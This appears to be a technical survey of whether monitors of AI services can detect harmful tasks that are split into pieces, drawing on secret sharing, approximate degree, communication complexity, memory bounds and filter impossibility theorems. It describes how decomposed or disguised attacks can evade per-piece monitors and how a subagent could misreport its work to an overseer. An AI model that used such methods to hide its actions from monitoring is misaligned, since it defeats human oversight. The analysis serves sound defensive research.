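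A monitor can need more pieces when harm is rarer, depending on whether the telltale feature appears in harmful or benign tasks. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, consider a feature that occurs with probability ε under one hypothesis and never under the other. If the feature occurs only under the rare hypothesis, about 1/ε observations are enough however rare that hypothesis is, because seeing the feature once rules out the other. If it occurs only under the common hypothesis, the number needed grows logarithmically as the rare hypothesis becomes rarer. Suppose 5% of benign pieces mention a colleague, harmful ones never do, and one task in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor must then read 135 pieces without such a mention before the task is as likely to be harmful as benign.

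These calculations all assume that the pieces are independent once the label is fixed, but real pieces often are not. If 5% of attackers use an unusual program that marks every message they send, and no benign user does, then 20 messages reveal no more than the first, and the joint distance stays at 0.05. Dependence can also help the monitor. In the two-bit task, each piece has ε = 0, but the pair has a distance of 1. Knowing ε for every piece therefore barely constrains the distance for the whole task, unless one also knows how the pieces depend on each other.

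### Pooling verdicts when no piece leaks

If the pieces behave like secret shares, with ε = 0 for each, a harmful task produces as many flags on average as a benign one, whatever the monitor looks for. If the pieces are also independent, the service gains no evidence by combining flags across them. When the pieces depend on each other, an alarm that sounds if the monitor flags any piece can still have some advantage, but that advantage is limited for every kind of dependence.

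Let α be the false-positive rate for whole tasks. A flag on any single piece stops the task, so the monitor cannot flag a given piece in more than a share α of benign tasks. By the basic bound, it flags that piece in at most a share α + ε of harmful tasks. The chance that at least one of K events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the service catches at most

K(α + ε)

of harmful tasks. With three pieces, α = 1% and ε = 0, this gives the 3% limit mentioned earlier. Hu and Wang prove a version of this bound in which the false-positive rate is set separately for each piece.

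The 3% is achievable. Suppose an odd word appears in all three pieces of 1% of benign tasks, and in exactly one piece of 3% of harmful tasks, with each position equally likely. Any given piece then contains the word 1% of the time in both kinds of task, so seeing one piece doesn't help tell them apart. Flagging the word still stops 1% of benign tasks and 3% of harmful ones, because each affected benign task gets three flags and each affected harmful task gets only one.

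In the two-bit task, two monitors that each flag every 1 also reach the bound once the service pools their verdicts. This works because a benign task contains either two 1s or none, while a harmful task contains exactly one. With K = 2, α = ½ and ε = 0, the bound is 2 × ½ = 1, and the service stops every harmful task.

How the monitors coordinate matters at stricter settings. If the service switches both monitors on for the same random 2% of tasks, it stops 1% of benign tasks and 2% of harmful ones, which is the limit for two pieces. If each monitor instead independently flags each 1 it sees with a probability of about 1%, the service stops 1% of benign tasks and only 1.005% of harmful ones.

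The bound is useful only when K(α + ε) is well below 1. For 20 pieces with α = 1% and ε = 0.05, it comes to 120%, which rules out nothing. Checking more pieces also raises the false-positive rate per task. A monitor that flags 5% of benign pieces may look acceptable when tested on single pieces, but if each task has 20 independent pieces and any flag stops the task, it would stop 64% of benign tasks.

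### Estimating the leak in real traffic

To apply these results to a real service, someone has to estimate ε. A lower bound is easy to find, because no monitor's true detection advantage can exceed ε. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, train a classifier on an even mix of two kinds of data and compute 1 − 2R, where R is its error rate. This equals ε if the classifier is the best possible, and is too low otherwise. Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the result exceeds ε only with a small probability chosen in advance.

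A lower bound on ε can show that checking pieces is worthwhile, but showing that it is hopeless requires an upper bound. Hore and Barber (2026) prove a limit on such upper bounds in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*. For continuous data, any method that gives a valid 95% upper bound on ε without assumptions about the distributions must return the trivial bound of 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds for samples of any size, even if the two distributions are identical. Samples of continuous data practically never contain the same value twice, so they cannot rule out that the two distributions have no values in common.

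Text is discrete, but long messages rarely repeat word for word, so the difficulty is similar. With M possible values, a reliable estimate takes many more than M/log M samples. A ten-word message drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary has 10³⁰ possible values, although few make sense as requests.

Hore and Barber instead add the same kind of random noise to both sets of data and measure the distance between the blurred versions, for which useful upper bounds do exist. By the data processing inequality, the blurred distance is never larger than the original. A small blurred distance would therefore limit a monitor that sees, say, noisy embeddings of the pieces, but a monitor that reads the exact text might still find a difference.

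Most experiments, including Hu and Wang's, report AUROC instead. Hu and Wang state that they do not estimate the distance directly. They also point out that a high AUROC proves that the distributions differ, but a value near 0.5 does not prove that they are close. For example, if half the harmful pieces were very short, half were very long, and all the benign ones were of medium length, a monitor that scored pieces by length would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though length separates the two groups perfectly.

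The two distributions also change over time, so there is no single pair to measure. Schnell makes this point about human and machine writing, which both change as models improve and writers adapt to them. Similarly, a monitoring service's ordinary users change their habits, and an attacker can choose new pieces after learning what the monitor catches, so an ε estimated on last month's attacks may not hold for next month's.

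Services also have few confirmed attacks to learn from, so researchers rely on benchmarks, whose harmful examples can leak in ways that real attacks may not. On R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded agent activity, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only each record's length had an AUROC of 0.940. By the formula above, this requires a distance of at least 0.65. When they matched the lengths of harmful and benign records, the classifier fell to chance.

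## How many pieces must be examined together?

A monitor may be able to read several pieces of a task together but not all of them. Two populations of n-piece tasks are *k-wise indistinguishable* if every set of k pieces has the same joint distribution in both. A monitor that reads only k pieces then has a detection advantage of zero, however it scores them. In the n-bit version of the two-bit task, where benign tasks have an even number of 1s and harmful tasks have an odd number, the two populations are (n − 1)-wise indistinguishable.

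The largest possible k depends on the assembly rule, the function that turns the pieces into a harmful or harmless whole. Suppose a task has seven components, each piece is a bit recording whether one component is present, and harm requires all seven. Attackers collect all seven in six tasks out of seven and none in the remaining one. Ordinary users always collect exactly six, with a random one missing. Each component is then present in six tasks out of seven in both populations, so a monitor that reads one piece cannot distinguish them, even though attackers complete the harmful set 86% of the time and ordinary users never do. Reading two pieces provides some evidence, because both components are present in 86% of attackers' tasks and only 71% of ordinary users' tasks.

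### Why polynomials set the limit

Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues (2016) found in *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets* that k depends on how well a polynomial can approximate the assembly rule. The polynomial's variables are the pieces, and its degree is the largest number of pieces multiplied together in any term. It approximates the rule to within e if its value is within e of the correct 0 or 1 for every combination of pieces. The rule's *approximate degree* is the lowest degree that achieves this, usually with e = 1/3.

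The theorem covers every rule on bits. Two k-wise indistinguishable populations can differ by more than ε in how often harm occurs if and only if no polynomial of degree k or less approximates the rule to within ε/2.

Half of the proof assumes that a polynomial p of degree k or less is always within e of the rule. Each term of p involves at most k pieces, so it has the same average in both populations, and so does p. The rate of harm in each population is the average of the rule, which is within e of the average of p. The two rates therefore differ by at most 2e.

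In the seven-piece example, let w be the number of components present. The polynomial (w − 3)/7 has degree 1 because w is the sum of the pieces. The rule is 0 for w = 0 to 6 and 1 for w = 7, while the polynomial rises from −3/7 at w = 0 to 3/7 at w = 6 and 4/7 at w = 7, so it is never off by more than 3/7. Populations that match on each piece taken separately can therefore differ by at most 6/7 in their rates of harm, which is the difference between the attackers and the ordinary users above.

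The other half of the proof uses linear programming duality. Finding the best polynomial of degree k is a linear program because it minimises an error subject to linear constraints, one pair for each combination of pieces. Every such program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each combination x a positive or negative weight g(x), chosen to maximise Σ g(x)f(x), where f is the assembly rule. The absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, and the weighted sum of every term of at most k pieces, taken over all combinations, must be zero.

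If no polynomial of degree k is within ε/2 of the rule, some set of weights makes this sum larger than ε/2. Doubling the positive weights gives one population, and doubling the absolute values of the negative weights gives the other. Because the weights cancel on every term of at most k pieces, the two populations have the same distribution on every set of k pieces. Their rates of harm differ by twice the sum, which is more than ε. In the example, the weights are 3/7 on "all seven present", 1/14 on "none present" and −1/2 shared among the seven ways to have six present. These are also the combinations where (w − 3)/7 is furthest from the rule.

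### Parity, majority and all pieces present

Parity is the hardest rule for a monitor. Suppose a shared folder starts out private, and each of n subagents may switch it between private and public. The folder ends up public when an odd number of subagents switch it. No polynomial of degree below n approximates this rule better than the constant ½, so a monitor that misses one subagent may have no information about whether the folder ends up public.

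Under the majority function, harm occurs when more than half of the pieces are present, as when someone swings a public vote by controlling most of the accounts. A monitor may then learn nothing from examining a constant fraction of the n pieces together.

When harm requires every piece, as in a plan that fails if any component is missing, the number is only about √n. *Approximate Bounded Indistinguishability* (Bogdanov and Williamson, 2017) gives constants for the opposite rule, where one piece is enough for harm, and by symmetry the same constants apply here. Views of √n/2 pieces can reveal nothing even when the rates of harm differ by at least 2/3. If views of 2√n pieces reveal nothing, the rates differ by at most 1/3. For n = 10,000, the number needed is therefore between 50 and 200 pieces.

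For seven pieces, the median in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, the linear program is small enough to solve exactly. The table gives the largest possible difference in the rate of harm between two populations that are k-wise indistinguishable:

| Pieces that reveal nothing (k) | Parity | Majority (at least 4) | All 7 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 56% |
| 3 | 100% | 48% | 29% |
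| 4 | 100% | 48% | 15% |
| 5 | 100% | 31% | 6% |
| 6 | 100% | 31% | 1.6% |

Only parity can hold in every harmful task and in no benign one without making any single piece more common in harmful tasks. Under majority or "all present", such perfect separation means that harmful tasks contain at least one more piece on average than benign tasks, so some piece must be more common in harmful tasks by at least 1/n. This leak is at least 14 percentage points for seven pieces, but can be as small as 0.01 points for 10,000. Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues' theorem has a version for perfect separation, in which the polynomial only has to be positive where the rule gives 1 and negative where it gives 0. For rules that depend only on the number of pieces present, the degree needed is the number of times the rule's output changes as that number rises from 0 to n, which is once for majority and for "all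 present", and n times for parity.

The difference between √n and n comes from how steep a polynomial can be. Averaging the polynomial over all orderings of the pieces gives a polynomial in the count w, of the same or lower degree, that has to jump between two neighbouring counts. An inequality of A. A. Markov limits the slope to d² on the interval from −1 to 1 for any polynomial of degree d that stays between −1 and 1 there. Rescaling the counts from 0 to n to fit that interval puts neighbours 2/n apart, so a jump of fixed size needs a slope proportional to n, and d has to be at least proportional to √n. (A full proof also has to control the polynomial between whole-number counts.) The Chebyshev polynomials reach the slope d² at the ends of the interval, where "all present" has its jump. In the middle of the interval the slope can be only about d, so majority needs a degree proportional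 to n.

Rules of the form "at least t of n pieces" lie in between. *Approximate Degree in Classical and Quantum Computing*, a survey by Bun and Thaler (2023), gives their approximate degree as on the order of √(nt) for t up to n/2. If harm takes any 100 of 10,000 pieces, examining on the order of 1,000 pieces together can reveal nothing. This is more than the 100 pieces needed for harm because those pieces could be anywhere among the 10,000.

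Real jobs often have layers, with subtasks that are themselves made of pieces. The survey lists as an open problem whether the approximate degree of a layered job is always the product of the degrees of its layers. Pednekar and Podder (2026), in *A General Composition Theorem for Approximate Degree*, proved that it is, up to a constant factor. Suppose a job has 100 subtasks of 100 pieces each. If harm requires every piece of every subtask, the degree is on the order of 10 × 10 = 100, which matches the √10,000 for all 10,000 pieces treated as a single layer. If harm requires most of the subtasks to be complete, the degree is on the order of 100 × 10 = 1,000.

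### Just above the threshold

If k pieces reveal nothing, k + 1 pieces may reveal everything or almost nothing. *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena* (Bogdanov, Mande and colleagues, 2019) points out that error-correcting codes can produce the sharpest possible change, from revealing nothing to revealing everything. For example, the Hamming code is a set of 16 seven-bit strings. Suppose a benign task is a random string from this set, a harmful task is such a string with its first bit flipped, and each bit is one piece. Any three bits reveal nothing about whether the task is benign or harmful. Of the 35 possible groups of four bits, four settle the question and the other 31 still reveal nothing. A monitor that knows which pieces to read therefore needs only four of the seven, but one that picks four at random succeeds 11% of the time.

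The change is gradual when the pieces are interchangeable, meaning that rearranging the pieces of a task does not change its probability. The 2019 paper proves that if k interchangeable pieces reveal nothing, the total variation distance for a larger view of t pieces is at most

O(t^(3/2)) · e^(−k²/(1156t)),

for t up to n/64. With the unstated constant taken as 1, this falls below 1 only for tasks of about a million pieces or more, so it says little about tasks of ordinary size. It also left open whether a monitor could be blind with half of the pieces and reliable with three quarters of them.

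Williamson (2021), in *Sharp indistinguishability bounds from non-uniform approximations*, settled the case t = k + 1 for every k, up to a polynomial factor. In May 2026, Williamson's *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* extended the result to every t between k and n. The bound is

n^O(1) · 2^(−t·I(k/t) + n·I(k/n)),

where I(x) = ½[(1 + x) log₂(1 + x) + (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)].

For n = 10,000, k = 5,000 and t = 7,500, I(2/3) ≈ 0.34998 and I(1/2) ≈ 0.18872. The exponent is −7,500 × 0.34998 + 10,000 × 0.18872 ≈ −2,624.8 + 1,887.2 = −737.6, so the distance is about 2^−738 before the polynomial factor. In a more explicit version of the theorem, that factor is at most about 100, so the distance is at most about 2^−731. Williamson also constructs populations that come close to this bound, with a distance of at least about 2^−744 in this case.

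The explicit version gives these limits for other views of the same 10,000 pieces:

| Pieces read together | Largest possible detection advantage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 |
| 7,500 | about 2^−731 |
| 9,000 | about 2^−228 |
| 9,900 | about 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

A monitor that misses only 1% of the pieces may be almost as blind as one that misses half. When k is small, monitors stay nearly blind over a much shorter range. If k is 50, meaning that 50 of the 10,000 pieces reveal nothing, as can happen when harm requires all 10,000, the advantage is at most about 0.0001 for a monitor that sees 100 pieces, but the limit rises to 0.15 for one that sees 200.

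An attacker could hardly count on this in practice, because the guarantee holds only if almost nothing leaks. Williamson's theorem also covers views of k pieces that have a small distance δ instead of zero. In the case of 5,000 and 7,500 pieces, it keeps the larger view's advantage below 1% only if δ is below about 10^−13. If δ is larger, the theorem no longer rules out that the monitor will succeed, though it doesn't prove that it will.

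### When the monitor sees a random sample

A monitor may miss pieces by chance, for instance because a service checks only some messages or loses some of its logs. If it sees each of ten pieces independently with probability 0.9, it sees all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Under the parity rule, it classifies the task perfectly when it has all ten pieces and can only guess otherwise, so its detection advantage is about 0.35.

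Some tasks need fewer pieces to give themselves away. Suppose that any eight of the ten pieces determine whether the task is harmful and seven reveal nothing, as in a Shamir scheme. The chance of seeing at least eight is the sum of the chances of seeing exactly eight, nine and ten:

45 · 0.9⁸ · 0.1² + 10 · 0.9⁹ · 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.93.

The same 90% coverage gives an advantage of 0.93 here, compared with 0.35 under parity. With 50% coverage, the advantage drops to 0.055.

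For tasks with many pieces, whether a monitor sees enough of them depends on whether its sampling rate is above or below the fraction required. Suppose a task has 100 pieces and any 80 determine the label. A monitor that has an independent 90% chance of seeing each piece will see enough of them more than 99.9% of the time, but with a 70% chance, it will see enough only 1.6% of the time.

The service can also sample whole tasks instead of separate pieces. Reading 90% of tasks in full takes as much reading as checking each piece with probability 0.9, but it gives an advantage of 0.90 under either ten-piece rule. Checking pieces separately gives 0.35 under parity and 0.93 under the threshold rule. A service that does not know which rule applies would therefore do better to sample whole tasks, provided it can tell which pieces belong together.

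### From worst cases to real tasks

The 2016 theorem proves that suitable populations exist, but real tasks may not resemble them. The proof constructs both populations together so that each hides the other. An attacker, however, can shape only the harmful tasks, because other users create the benign ones.

Suppose the pieces of benign tasks are independent fair coin flips. If an attacker's tasks match benign ones on every group of pieces up to some constant size, which doesn't depend on n, the rates of harm stay within 1/3 of each other under both majority and "all present". An attacker who wants harm to be much more common than that must leave a difference visible in some small group of pieces. The figures of √n and a constant fraction of n apply only when benign traffic has a structure that helps the attacker. Parity is an exception, because harm under parity stays hidden from views of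 n − 1 pieces even when the benign pieces are almost independent.

The theorem does give monitors one guarantee for all traffic. If the rates of harm in two populations differ by more than a polynomial of low degree k allows, the populations must also differ in some view of k pieces. That difference can be tiny. When harm means "at least one piece present", Bogdanov and Williamson construct populations whose rates of harm differ by at least 2/3, although a view of any k pieces, for k up to n/2, distinguishes them with an advantage of at most 2^(−c·n/k) for some constant c. They start with a smaller hidden task and scatter its pieces at random among empty ones, so a view of moderate size usually contains too few of them to reveal anything. Seeing more than √n pieces may therefore help little until the view covers a substantial fraction of the task.

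Real pieces are also much larger than bits. A message can carry thousands of bits, and the exact link with approximate degree no longer holds for pieces that large. This can favour the attacker. Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues construct fairly simple rules, with one layer of ANDs feeding into an OR, for which 99% of the pieces reveal nothing and all of them together reveal the label almost perfectly. The construction spreads each hidden bit over many pieces, so a monitor that misses a few pieces loses most of the hidden bits. But if a short series of yes-or-no questions about the pieces can decide whether the whole is harmful, pieces of any size can hide the answer only from monitors that see at most about √(n log n) pieces.

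*Bounded Indistinguishability for Simple Sources* (Bogdanov, Dinesh and colleagues, 2022) examines populations that simple procedures can generate, including some that arise in cryptography, rather than worst cases. It finds that part of the answer depends on an unproved conjecture about simple circuits. Nobody has shown which of these categories, if any, describes the requests that reach an AI service.

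Experiments offer limited guidance on how much harder an attack is to detect when it is split into more pieces, because Hu and Wang's main tests split each attack into only three. In those tests, splitting alone did not make attacks match benign traffic. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, a detector that read one step at a time had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 against attacks that were only split. It fell to about 0.50 only after the researchers also made each fragment look benign.

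## Is it enough to collect all the pieces?

A service's monitors can fail to detect the harm in a task even if they read every piece of it between them. Monitors that read separate pieces may leave out what matters when they report to a central monitor. A monitor that reads all the pieces in turn may not retain enough of the earlier ones. Even a monitor that has all the pieces at once may be unable to work out what they do together.

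### Short reports to a central monitor

In the example of the two clinics, a task is harmful when both requests concern the same clinic. Suppose a separate monitor reads each request and sends a one-bit report to a central monitor. If the reports state whether each request looks suspicious, they give no information about whether the task is harmful, because "north" and "south" are equally likely in harmful and benign tasks. If the reports instead state which clinic each request concerns, the central monitor can classify every task correctly. Both kinds of report are one bit long, but the second lets the central monitor compare the two clinics, which is necessary because neither request alone shows whether the task is harmful.

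An engineer who does not know in advance which fact will matter has to let the monitors send more. Communication complexity, a field that Andrew Yao founded in 1979, measures how much more. In the basic setting, two parties each hold a string of L bits and want to answer a question about both strings. The field counts the bits they have to exchange in the worst case and ignores the computation each party does. One party can always send its whole string and the other can reply with the answer, so a yes-or-no question never requires more than L + 1 bits.

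Some questions require far less communication. Suppose one subagent reads a confidential file, another uploads a file, and the service wants to know whether the two files are the same. Without randomness, comparing two L-bit files takes L bits of communication. If the report on the confidential file were shorter, two different files would produce the same report, and whoever compared it with the uploaded file could not tell which one it described. *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate*, a 2012 paper, gives the exact total as L + 1 bits, including the answer.

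If the monitors share random numbers, each needs to report only a few bits to check whether their files are equal. The inner product of two strings is 1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. Each monitor computes the inner product of its file with the same random string and reports the result. Equal files always give the same result, and different files give different results half the time. With 20 random strings, each report is 20 bits long, and two different files pass as equal less than once in a million times, whether they contain a thousand bits or a billion. This guarantee holds only if the files do not depend on the random strings, so the service has to keep those strings secret from its users.

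Randomness that each monitor generates for itself is less useful. If one monitor reports directly to the other, it must send on the order of log L bits, which *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes as "radically better than deterministic protocols". If both report to a third party, they must send on the order of √L bits. *On the Role of Shared Randomness in Simultaneous Communication* (Bavarian, Gavinsky and Ito, 2015) proves that any correlation between the two monitors' random numbers, however slight, brings this back down to a number of bits that does not depend on L.

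These fingerprints detect only exact copies, and other comparisons require much more communication. Suppose one subagent compiles a list of patients, another compiles a list of employees, and harm occurs if anyone is on both lists. With L possible people, each list can be written as L bits, one per person. Alexander Razborov proved that to check whether two such lists overlap, monitors must exchange a number of bits proportional to L in the worst case, even if they use randomness and may sometimes be wrong. Short lists take fewer bits, because a monitor can send the names.

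If harm depends on the inner product of the two pieces themselves, the monitors have to send almost everything. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives a lower bound of about L − 1 bits for monitors that use private randomness and rarely make mistakes. Shared randomness does not help, and giving the central monitor one of the pieces in full is not enough.

To see why, suppose the pieces x and y are random and the task is harmful when their inner product is 1. The central monitor knows y but has only an a-bit report on x. If the reports divide the possible strings evenly, N = 2^(L−a) candidates for x remain. The monitor gains something only if more of these candidates give one answer than the other. Let d(y) be the share of candidates that give 0 minus the share that give 1. Squaring d(y) produces one term for each of the N² pairs of candidates. Two different candidates give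 the same answer for half of all possible y and opposite answers for the other half, so their terms average to zero. Only the N pairs of a candidate with itself remain, and the average of d(y)² is N/N² = 1/N. The typical imbalance is therefore at most 1/√N, which limits the detection advantage to about

2^(−(L−a)/2).

Dividing the strings unevenly does not improve on this. For a piece of 1,000 bits, a report of 980 bits leaves an advantage of at most about 0.001.

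The inner product is hard because the second piece determines which positions of the first one matter, and the monitor that reads the first piece cannot see the second. The parity of all the bits in both pieces is easy by comparison, because each monitor only has to report whether its own piece has an odd number of 1s, and the central monitor compares the two reports. Parity is therefore one of the rules that need the least communication when every piece is monitored, even though it is the worst rule for a monitor that misses a piece.

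L bits is also a small amount of data in absolute terms. A 1,000-word message is about 6 kilobytes, which a service can easily forward in full. These limits matter when reports are short by design, for example to reduce how much the central monitor reads or to keep users' messages private.

### When another monitor adds something

A service might try to make up for poor reports by adding more monitors. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a condition for when this can help. It represents an observer as a partition, which sorts all possible situations into cells. The observer cannot tell apart two situations in the same cell, so anything it computes, including a verdict, must be the same for both.

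The *join* of several observers' partitions puts two situations in the same cell only if every one of those partitions does. If each partition is a grid drawn over the same map, the join is all the grids overlaid. By Mahran's join criterion, a new monitor adds to what a group can distinguish if and only if it separates at least one pair of situations that the others together do not.

In one of Mahran's examples, the situations are worked solutions to a problem. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer that is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possibilities. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts these into ten cells, each containing a valid and a flawed solution. An observer who checks only the reasoning sorts them into two cells. The join of the two partitions has 20 cells, so together the judge and the observer can tell all the solutions apart. A second judge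 who reads only the final answer would add nothing, however capable.

The clinic example has four possible tasks, because each of the two requests can concern the north or the south clinic. A monitor that reports the clinic in the first request has two cells, and so does one that reports the clinic in the second. Their join separates all four tasks. If the monitors instead report only how suspicious their requests look, and give both clinics the same score, each has a single cell that contains all four tasks. The join of any number of such monitors also has only one cell.

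Meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient for detecting more harm. A monitor that records the time of each request nearly always separates new situations, but it helps only if the time is related to harm. The partitions are also free of noise, and Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to observers that confuse two situations only some of the time. Real monitors do this, which is why averaging several verdicts from the same model can help in practice, even though the extra verdicts add nothing under the criterion. The join also assumes that whoever combines the observers' readings receives each one in full, which requires the amount of communication described above.

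Mahran also considers reports that come from the monitored system itself. Suppose a central monitor reads a subagent's summary of its own work and a log that the subagent cannot change. If the monitor checks the summary against the log, the subagent can misrepresent only what the log does not show. Without that check, the subagent can also misrepresent what the log does show.

### Remembering the earlier pieces

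A single monitor that reads every piece as it arrives needs no reports, but it does need enough memory to apply its rule. Some rules require very little. To find the parity of a long series of bits, the monitor can store one bit and flip it each time a 1 arrives. To stop a task after five flags, it only has to count to five, which takes three bits.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, describe a test between two distributions that can reach any desired accuracy with only three memory states, provided that something else counts the samples. They regard this as an absurd result of leaving out the counter's memory, but a counter for a million samples needs only 20 bits. A monitor given the exact distributions of benign and harmful pieces may therefore need almost no memory.

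Memory becomes a serious constraint when the monitor has to discover the rule. The standard example is parity learning. Some of n switches are secretly wired to a lamp, which lights when an odd number of the wired switches are on. Each sample shows a random setting of all the switches and whether the lamp is lit. The task is to find which switches are wired. Formally, x is an unknown string of n bits, and each sample consists of a random n-bit string a and its inner product with x modulo 2.

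Finding x is easy for a learner with enough memory. Each sample is a linear equation in the n unknown bits of x, and slightly more than n samples usually determine them. Storing those samples takes about n² bits. A learner with much less memory can test each possible x in turn against fresh samples, but there are 2ⁿ possibilities.

Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that there is no good compromise between these methods. A learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n, even with unlimited computation between samples. For n = 1,000, the threshold is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes.

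The main idea of the proof is to count memory states. Suppose each state records some equations that the secret string is known to satisfy. To reach a particular state with many equations, the learner must receive samples that fit those equations closely. Each random sample has an exponentially small probability of bringing the learner closer to that state, and the learner needs a number of such steps proportional to n. The probability of reaching any such state is therefore of the form 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. A learner with too little memory has so few states that its total probability of reaching any of these is still small. The harder part of Raz's proof shows that every other learner behaves approximately like one whose states record equations.

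The 40,000-bit figure is an illustration, not a guarantee for n = 1,000. Raz proves that the number of samples needed grows like 2^(αn) for some positive α, but doesn't give the value of α. By contrast, Raz notes that a learner with about n²/4 bits of memory can succeed with a modest number of samples. For n = 1,000, that is 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes.

Storage on this scale costs a service practically nothing, but a short summary or an embedding can still be too small. A 500-word summary has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits per character, and ordinary English uses only a fraction of that capacity. An embedding of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. Both are below the threshold, so a monitor that replaces a user's history with either one may lose a pattern that the full history contains.

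A monitor's job is usually to detect that a pattern exists. Garg, Kothari and Raz (2020), in *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG*, found that this can take about as much memory as learning exactly what the pattern is. In one of their problems, a source produces n-bit messages that either are completely random or all obey the same n/2 hidden parity rules. Telling the two cases apart takes either memory on the order of n² bits or exponentially many messages.

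With enough memory, the problem is again easy. If the messages obey the rules, at least one message in any set of n/2 + 1 is the XOR of some of the others. This almost never happens with random messages when n is large. For n = 1,000, the monitor has to store 501 messages, or about 63 kilobytes. The bound is much weaker when each rule involves only a few bits. In a version where each message gives the parity of about k out of n hidden bits, or else a random bit, a monitor needs either memory on the order of nk or a number of messages exponential in k. If k is small, collecting that many messages may be practical.

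These theorems fit monitoring only loosely. In parity learning, the learner gets a correct label with every sample, which a monitor almost never has. The hidden rule is random, whereas a service has some idea of what harmful tasks look like. The samples are random too, while real messages have structure that a monitor can use to summarize them. Most importantly, the learner sees each sample only once, whereas a service that keeps its logs can reread the relevant messages when something later makes them look important. Raz's bound therefore applies only to a monitor that keeps just a running summary and deletes the originals.

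### Working out what the pieces do

A monitor that receives and keeps every piece in full must still determine what the pieces amount to together. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) gave two arguments that no filter can do this reliably for everything a language model reads or writes.

The first argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory. No algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a given permitted set, unless the set includes all behaviours or none. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a certain file, it could also be used to tell whether any program that leaves the file alone ever finishes. It would only need to check a copy of that program with an instruction added at the end to delete the file. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine whether a program finishes.

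Glukhov and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They consider it relevant anyway because decades of work on detecting malware have shown how difficult it is to predict what a program will do. But the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A cautious checker can let no harmful program through by blocking every program it cannot prove safe, though it will also block some innocent ones. A service would need to know how high its false-positive rate would be, which the theorem does not address.

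The other argument concerns text. A harmful text remains harmful after a reversible transformation, such as encryption, if the recipient knows how to reverse it. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any transformation the user specifies, and that the filter receives only the output and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking output could then be a transformed version of a harmful one, so a filter that has to block every output that might be harmful to someone must block everything or nothing.

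The proof is valid, but its standard is extremely strict. A soup recipe could in principle be a coded message, but this possibility hardly changes the odds that it is one, so a filter that weighs probabilities can let the recipe through. The filter in the theorem also cannot see the user's instructions, which might reveal the transformation. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a filter may be unable to tell what complicated instructions will do without running them, which brings back the problem with programs. They also acknowledge that language models often make mistakes when applying transformations, although tools such as code interpreters help. The conference version, *Position* (2024), concludes more cautiously that the meaning of outputs "can become impossible to verify" when a model can encrypt them.

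A later argument borrows from Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any set of guardrails. Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards agency, which announced the result in June 2026 in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model...*

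Vassilev's argument does not establish this conclusion. The unprovable statement in the proof is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than some number of bits. This concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful, and blocking a prompt does not require knowing how far it can be compressed. A guardrail that blocks every prompt has no gaps, so an impossibility theorem must require the guardrail to let innocent prompts through. Vassilev's theorem does not include this requirement. The agency's practical advice does not depend on the proof. It recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that get past their guardrails, update the guardrails accordingly, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

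### Filters and cryptography

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. The filter may query the model during its training but has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The innocent prompts must be varied enough that nobody could list them.

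Their theorems rely on standard assumptions in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a secret key can read. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing time to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel. Under these assumptions, there are models for which the following filters fail:

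| What the filter checks | Special condition | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None | Time-lock puzzles exist | All that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts | The model and the user share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
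| Outputs | Harm is hard to judge from the output | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model |

A filter runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which covers practically any filter a service could use. A filter "fails" here in the strong sense that its detection advantage is negligible. Another theorem covers filters that edit prompts instead of only blocking them, but it assumes a kind of hidden watermark that survives the edits.

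With a time-lock puzzle, the total variation distance can be close to 1 because the prompt contains all the information needed to recognise the harm, but the filter cannot extract it in time. In secret sharing, by contrast, the evidence is missing from the monitor's view. The version with a shared secret key is closer to secret sharing, since the key acts as a missing piece. Ball and colleagues note that for a single harmful prompt, this version needs no cryptographic assumption.

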